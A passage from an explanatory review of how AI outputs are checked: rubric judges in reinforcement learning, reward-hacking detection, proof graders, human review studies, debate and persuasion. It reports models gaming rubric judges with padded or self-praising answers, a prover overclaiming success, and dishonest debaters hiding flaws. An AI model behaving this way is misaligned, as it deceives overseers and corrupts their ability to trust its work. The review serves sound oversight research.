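By the end of training, most of the weak judge's new credit went to criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet. These figures are conservative because all three panel members had to reject a criterion for it to count as unmet. Repeating the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 points.

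A rising share doesn't prove that the number of false credits was growing, because the share would also rise if real improvements became rarer. But other measurements show that the answers eventually got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, even though the scores given by the weak judge kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Training against the weak judge therefore improved the model at first, and the harm came from continuing for too long. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

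Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort more than 53,000 false credits by cause, and found three common errors:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In the bicarbonate example, this would mean crediting the last criterion for the calculation alone, which would raise the overdose answer's reward from 0.29 to 0.47.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. It might read "start with 150 mEq" and assume that the answer had explained the danger of overcorrecting.
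- In 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a general remark about careful dosing where the criterion asked for a particular dose.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Stronger judges seem to make all the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

The panel's members are also language models, so they may make the same mistakes as the judges they check. The researchers compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a score that combines accuracy on passes and on fails. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and the strong judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which is surprisingly close given how often it disagreed with the panel. The answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 models. The results therefore support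 using the panel as a general grader, but they are weaker evidence for the case that matters most here, which is grading answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

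The ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain this reversal. Training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Overall quality fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every way it might mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the answers met more of the inclusion criteria, they made more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims barely changed, so the number of mistakes seems to have grown mainly because the answers made more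 claims.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. They required a score for conciseness, and a lower score for a long list with several errors than for a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are themselves a kind of rubric, which favours the original model's short answers. Someone who wanted a thorough answer might not mind the extra length, but would presumably still mind the extra false claims.

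HealthBench's rubrics put more of their weight, about 22%, on avoiding faults, and overall quality on its questions fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, but the questions also differed, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by changing only that weight.

An error in applying the rubric needs a different fix from an error in the rubric itself. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend 150 mEq, and the judge marks it as met when the answer recommends 780. The criterion is fine, so a stronger judge using the same rubric would fix the problem. But suppose another answer recommends 150 mEq, meets every other criterion, and adds a false claim about another drug. Even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because no criterion covers that claim. To find the missing criterion, somebody has to judge the answer without relying on the rubric.

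Overall quality still fell less under the strong judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge.

### Changing the criteria during training

A model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which may satisfy the criterion "well organised" whatever the content. If that criterion counts towards the reward at every step, training keeps reinforcing the habit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all attempts at a question with the same reduced rubric so that the scores are comparable.

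They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to measure quality on separate benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Stronger judge's score | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
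| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs a trustworthy second judge to know when to stop.

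The gain in medicine may also be partly luck. Most settings had only one run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% late in training and the other 23.1%, while the run with the full rubric averaged 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be luck, though it also comes from single runs.

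Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the medical results again include the noisy pair of runs. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

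After 600 steps with half the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini still credited more than a third of all criteria that the stronger judge rejected. Both judges also graded against rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether dropout helps with faults that a rubric omits.

Motwani and colleagues instead add one new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps. The newest criterion receives half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%. The judge also compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A trick therefore adds little reward once all the model's stories use it.

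Their model was still improving after 1,000 steps. At that point, GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to the original model's about 74% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Somebody still has to write the criteria and choose their order, and changing the weights won't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Another approach is to look for a rubric's gaps before a model can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that does this with several language-model agents. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric requires only that the answer name Paris. An attacking agent writes "Paris, a city in Asia", which gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault. A repairing agent then revises the rubric, and the system keeps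 the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds pass without a change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacking agent only described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty answer.

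Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, but often by a small margin. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% under the best earlier method. The strongest model's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2%. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, so the results also depend on how a model rates quality.

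RubricArmor can repair only the faults that its own judge detects. If the judge wrongly marks a good answer as faulty, the new criterion will penalise good answers from then on. A model in training also makes thousands of attempts, so it may still find a gap that the attacker missed.

### Detecting reward hacking during training

It is hard to test a reward-hacking detector on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the judge. Answers received a bonus if they contained certain words, praised themselves, offered the reader a blessing or followed a particular format. The researchers recorded this bonus separately, so they could see when it began to dominate.

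A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On health questions, it started using blessings at about step 68 but didn't start praising itself until about step 460. Early in training, good answers were about as likely as bad ones to contain a blessing but less likely to contain self-praise, so ordinary training initially discouraged self-praise. This probably delayed the model's discovery that self-praise earned a bonus. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8% before training. It rose to 47.4% with an unbiased judge and fell to 36.1% with the bonus for self-praise.

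The researchers then built an agent that reads the training log, including the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate record of the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model has found, and narrows down when the shortcut took hold. The agent detected all six cases, and the best version's timing estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code also detected all six, but its estimates were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three cases.

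Each of these runs had one planted bias, but an ordinary judge may have many subtle ones at once. The agent only flags a problem, so a person still has to work out how to fix the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When it stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped improving, even if the training judge's score is still rising. In all four runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score never showed when to stop.

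This method uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the method indicated improvement to the end, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

### Models that grade proofs written in prose

A proof in ordinary language is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a medical answer. No program can check it with certainty, but it is either valid or not, and one false step makes it invalid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such proofs and then used it to train a model that writes them.

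Mathematical experts first graded a sample of proofs written by an earlier model. They gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader had to list any problems it found and predict the experts' score, and its reward was

1 − |predicted score − experts' score|

A grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a score of 0 and inventing the reason. The team therefore trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the problems the grader listed were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured that increase, and the grader had been trained on its verdicts, so the true improvement may be smaller.

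When asked to check its own work, the proof-writing model tended to claim success even where the separate grader easily found flaws. This changed when honest self-assessment made up 24% of the reward and the quality of the proof made up the other 76%. A worthless proof that the model called perfect earned 0, a worthless proof whose flaws it correctly explained earned 0.24, and a perfect proof that it recognised as perfect earned 1. The model therefore scored higher for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and higher still for fixing it.

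As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and experts needed more time to label each proof. The team replaced the experts with repeated checking. The grader examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any problems it reported. A proof received the low score if enough reports of a flaw held up, and a 1 if none did. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. It relies on confirming a specific error being easier than finding one, as does Christiano's proposal for overseeing AI.

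For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results, so the scores don't depend on the learned grader. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

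Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than it sounds if the checks tend to miss the same errors, which is more likely here because the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

Still, a proof grader has some advantages over a judge of medical answers. Its rubric mostly penalizes errors and gaps, so adding material to a proof creates more chances to lose marks. Experts can usually settle a disagreement about a proof by finding the step that fails, so the training labels are fairly reliable. Researchers can also translate some accepted proofs into Lean and count how many are wrong, an exact check that doesn't exist for short stories or most medical advice.

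## Studies of people checking work they could not produce

Rubrics and learned judges still depend on people, who write the criteria, supply the labels and decide whether a grader is any good. As AI systems improve, these people will increasingly have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most kinds of work. Leike hoped to have AI do alignment research while people evaluated the results. That plan makes sense only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

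Some of the evidence comes from everyday life. Football fans who could never play professionally can see which team is winning. Buyers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working, and Leike argues that if companies learned nothing from these evaluations, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

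Wentworth's objection about biased samples applies here too. A sport that spectators couldn't follow would attract few of them, so popular sports are bound to be easy to judge. Leike also mentions that buyers judge nutritional supplements badly, because measuring what a supplement contains takes expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality supplements often flood the market. A buyer may take a useless supplement for years without finding out, whereas a phone's battery life becomes clear within days.

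Leike grants several exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data contains one. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. When running a program would be dangerous, a reviewer has to find any hidden fault by reading the code, and Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier. Someone overseeing a powerful AI system that may be dishonest is likely to encounter both deceptive work and code that is too dangerous to run.

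### What the NeurIPS experiments measured

Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet two separate committees reach the same decision on 77% of papers.

That figure comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As organisers of the 2021 conference, they copied 10% of the submissions and sent the copies to separate committees without telling the reviewers. Of the 882 papers analysed, both committees accepted 99 and neither accepted 580, so they agreed on 679, or 77%.

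Most papers fail, so two committees would often agree even if they drew lots. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, which gives

agreement by chance = 0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 0.65

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if both had chosen at random. Their agreement was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

The 77% includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Both copies of each paper were withdrawn together, so the committees could not disagree about them. Without these papers, agreement was 73%, compared with 61% by chance. But many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, and if those disagreements are counted as agreements, the figure rises from 77% to 84%.

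Leike also cites 94% agreement between two committees on which papers deserve a talk or other special attention. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Agreement was high because both committees passed over nearly every paper, and random choices would also have given about 94%. Leike contrasts the committees with people who rate AI answers, who agree 70% to 80% of the time. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would be further above chance than the committees' 94%.

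Even perfect agreement would not show that the decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) make this point in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, about a similar experiment they ran at the 2014 conference. Two committees that both judged papers by number of references would agree every time and still choose badly. After adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence's statistical model attributes about half of the variation in scores to opinions that other reviewers did not share.

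To get some idea of whether the reviewers were right, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see.

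More reviewing time might not solve the problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors, who had spent far longer on their papers than any reviewer. Two people who had written several papers together disagreed about which paper was better around a third of the time. This seems to be partly because researchers want different things from a paper, so they disagree about the specification itself.

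The NeurIPS results support a modest version of Leike's claim. Twelve hours of reading gives some information about work that took 1,000 hours, especially about whether it is poor. But the committees were choosing papers for a conference, and reviewers normally trust authors to report their experiments honestly, so the results are weak evidence about whether reviewers would catch a fault that a capable author had tried to hide.

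### Checking with a model's help

AI can help reviewers as well as add to their work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers received the comments privately, about an hour after submitting, and could ignore them. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative. Neither the added length nor the readers' judgement shows whether the reviews became more accurate.

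In earlier experiments, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a model wrote critiques of answers, which people could use when writing their own critiques. Leike reports that the model's critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in almost the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for mistakes that arose naturally in AI-written code. The models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so they are mainly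 useful as early evidence that the method can work.

People can confirm the flaws that a critic reports, but they can't be sure that none remain. If people working alone find four of an answer's ten flaws, finding 50% more with a critic's help brings the total to six, and four remain. Suppose instead that half of all answers contain one serious flaw, and a critic finds it 80% of the time. When the critic reports a flaw and a person confirms it, they know the answer is flawed. When the critic reports nothing, there is still a one-in-six chance that the answer is flawed. If a second, equally accurate critic also reports nothing, that chance falls to about 4% if the two critics miss flaws independently, but stays at one in six if they miss the same ones.

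Help can also make people too trusting. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found less benefit. They told people that a model was usually but not always right, then tested two simple ways of helping them judge its answers. Neither helped overall, though reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

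Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This can happen without anyone judging the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60%, while the model scores 75%. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they will score 80%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows. On factual questions in the earlier experiment, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, which would be surprising if the gains came from cross-examining the model.

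### How debate works

When an assistant gives only one side, the judge has to notice what is missing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system argue against the first. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

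Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, which is whether the express service is fast enough, and doesn't have to compare every possible destination.

Irving and colleagues show more exactly how this works with a mathematical example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. She then has to divide her three between 9–12 and 13–16, and so on. After four challenges she is claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime, and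 the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 challenges are enough, and the judge still only has to add small totals and check one number.

With one agent, a judge can decide whether there exists an answer that passes a quick check, which covers the problems in the complexity class NP. With a two-turn debate, the judge can decide whether there exists a statement by Alice that holds up for all replies by Bob. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with only one quick check by the judge at the end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge does not have to read the whole debate. The number of bits they must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds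 at most a fixed number of bits.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, a small program that could see only six. The judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% without the debate. The agents could not lie about a pixel, but debaters who use ordinary language can misdescribe almost anything.

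### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. An efficient test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater denies this by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range, as Bob did with the primes. Since nobody knows how to find the factors, the honest debater can only say that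 there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long. The arguments about physics were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They then defend that claim in the same way, and so on. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the judge has time to examine 20, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. A sound argument of the same length would usually look the same to the judge.

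This weakens Christiano's earlier case for delegating work to AI, which relied on a capable helper to find the weak point for a person to confirm. In these debates, people could have confirmed the flaw easily, but nobody could find it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a failure, so the argument must either be fairly short or remain sound unless many of its steps are wrong. They also think experts are often justifiably confident in conclusions they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

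Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They require the person making the argument, rather than the honest critic, to find a specific error. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob states how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show which probability is unreasonable.

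However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If an argument needs all of 100 independent steps to hold, reducing each step's probability from 100% to 99% reduces the chance that they all hold to 37%. The method works only for arguments that survive such small changes. A programmer could provide one by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test. When no such argument is available, the method rejects the claim, which is safe but may lose a good answer.

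The main theorem in an earlier version of this paper was wrong because it defined these small changes incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

### Trials with human and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each had one true and one false answer, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was false half the time. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic, and also tested several language models as judges:

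| Share of judgments that were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Individual judges improved by 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they would have gained almost nine points by guessing, which gives 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in this condition, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. The best result came from groups that voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve the result further.

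When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. In panels of three, copies with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one (25.8% compared with 17.7%). When the panel was made up of different models, those with the wrong answer switched more often.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to the first evidence presented. They did this equally often for the true side and the false side. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had used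 such tactics, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the study used only four stories and the true side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, which suggests that telling judges what to look for might help.

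In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether each solution was right. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where the judge tended to treat the critic's objection as just another opinion. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds of argument were not worth running in this setting. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

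These trials all used models that had already been trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, used the judge's verdict as the reward during training. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

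Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. This worked only when critiques were limited to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

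### Why persuasiveness matters when approval is the reward

People can also give too much weight to quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI systems changed strangers' views on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on research and could earn bonuses. The debaters increased agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

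The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicion that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, which suggests that they were largely unable to tell false claims from accurate ones.

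This is a problem if a search loop uses people's approval as its reward. Suppose a judge approves 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a more persuasive style raises these figures to 90% and 85%. Both right and wrong answers now earn more reward, so training will favour the new style. But the judge's approval used to multiply the odds that an answer was right by 1.5, and now multiplies them by only about 1.06. The measured score has gone up, while the judge has become almost useless as a verifier. This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did when medical answers trained on rubrics filled up with extra claims.

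Hackenburg and colleagues did not study this kind of training, and their results may not carry over directly. The AI argued about policy questions, which often have no right answer, and nobody was there to contradict it. A good opponent might cancel some of the AI's advantage, though the detective stories suggest that rhetoric still has some effect when the other side can reply.

The AI's persuasive effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a training loop normally records a judge's approval straight away, so it would reward the answer before the judge changed their mind.

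## Automated alignment research as a test case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Developers can't measure this directly, because they can't try every situation a future model will meet or safely give it real power as a test. But they can score parts of it, such as how often a model drops a correct answer because a user disagrees. The field therefore includes both tasks that suit a search loop and tasks with a very weak specification. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did some of the tasks that can be scored.

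### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate this situation with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small "teacher" model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The student can end up better than its teacher, because it may already have most of the abilities the task requires and need the labels mainly to learn which question to answer.

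The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The "best accuracy" is what the same student achieves when it trains on true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with true labels. A student that reaches 70% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with true labels.

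### The April experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The student, which had 4 billion parameters to its teacher's 0.5 billion, had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

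Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. An agent could propose an idea, train models and send predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The researchers had removed the true labels from the workspaces.

They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their results. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea using little compute before committing to a full training run.

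Some of their methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, used the fact that a preference between two answers should not depend on their order. It favoured versions of the student whose preferences were confident and stayed the same when the answers were swapped, a consistency check that needs no true labels.

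The comparison with people is less one-sided than 0.97 against 0.23 suggests. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their test scores, which tends to inflate the best score.

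Still, the result fits the plan that Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, proposed in 2022, in which AI does alignment research and people evaluate it. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They expect this to change if agents are optimised only for results, because nothing would then favour methods that people can understand.

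### Trying the methods elsewhere

A method for supervising future AI needs to work on more than one set of chatbot answers, so the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematics answers and computer programs. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

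They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's infrastructure for training commercial models. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the method with a PGR of 0.97 has apparently not been tested this way.

The method in the trial estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the student's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. They also accept a more general explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. One trial of one method can't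 distinguish between these explanations.

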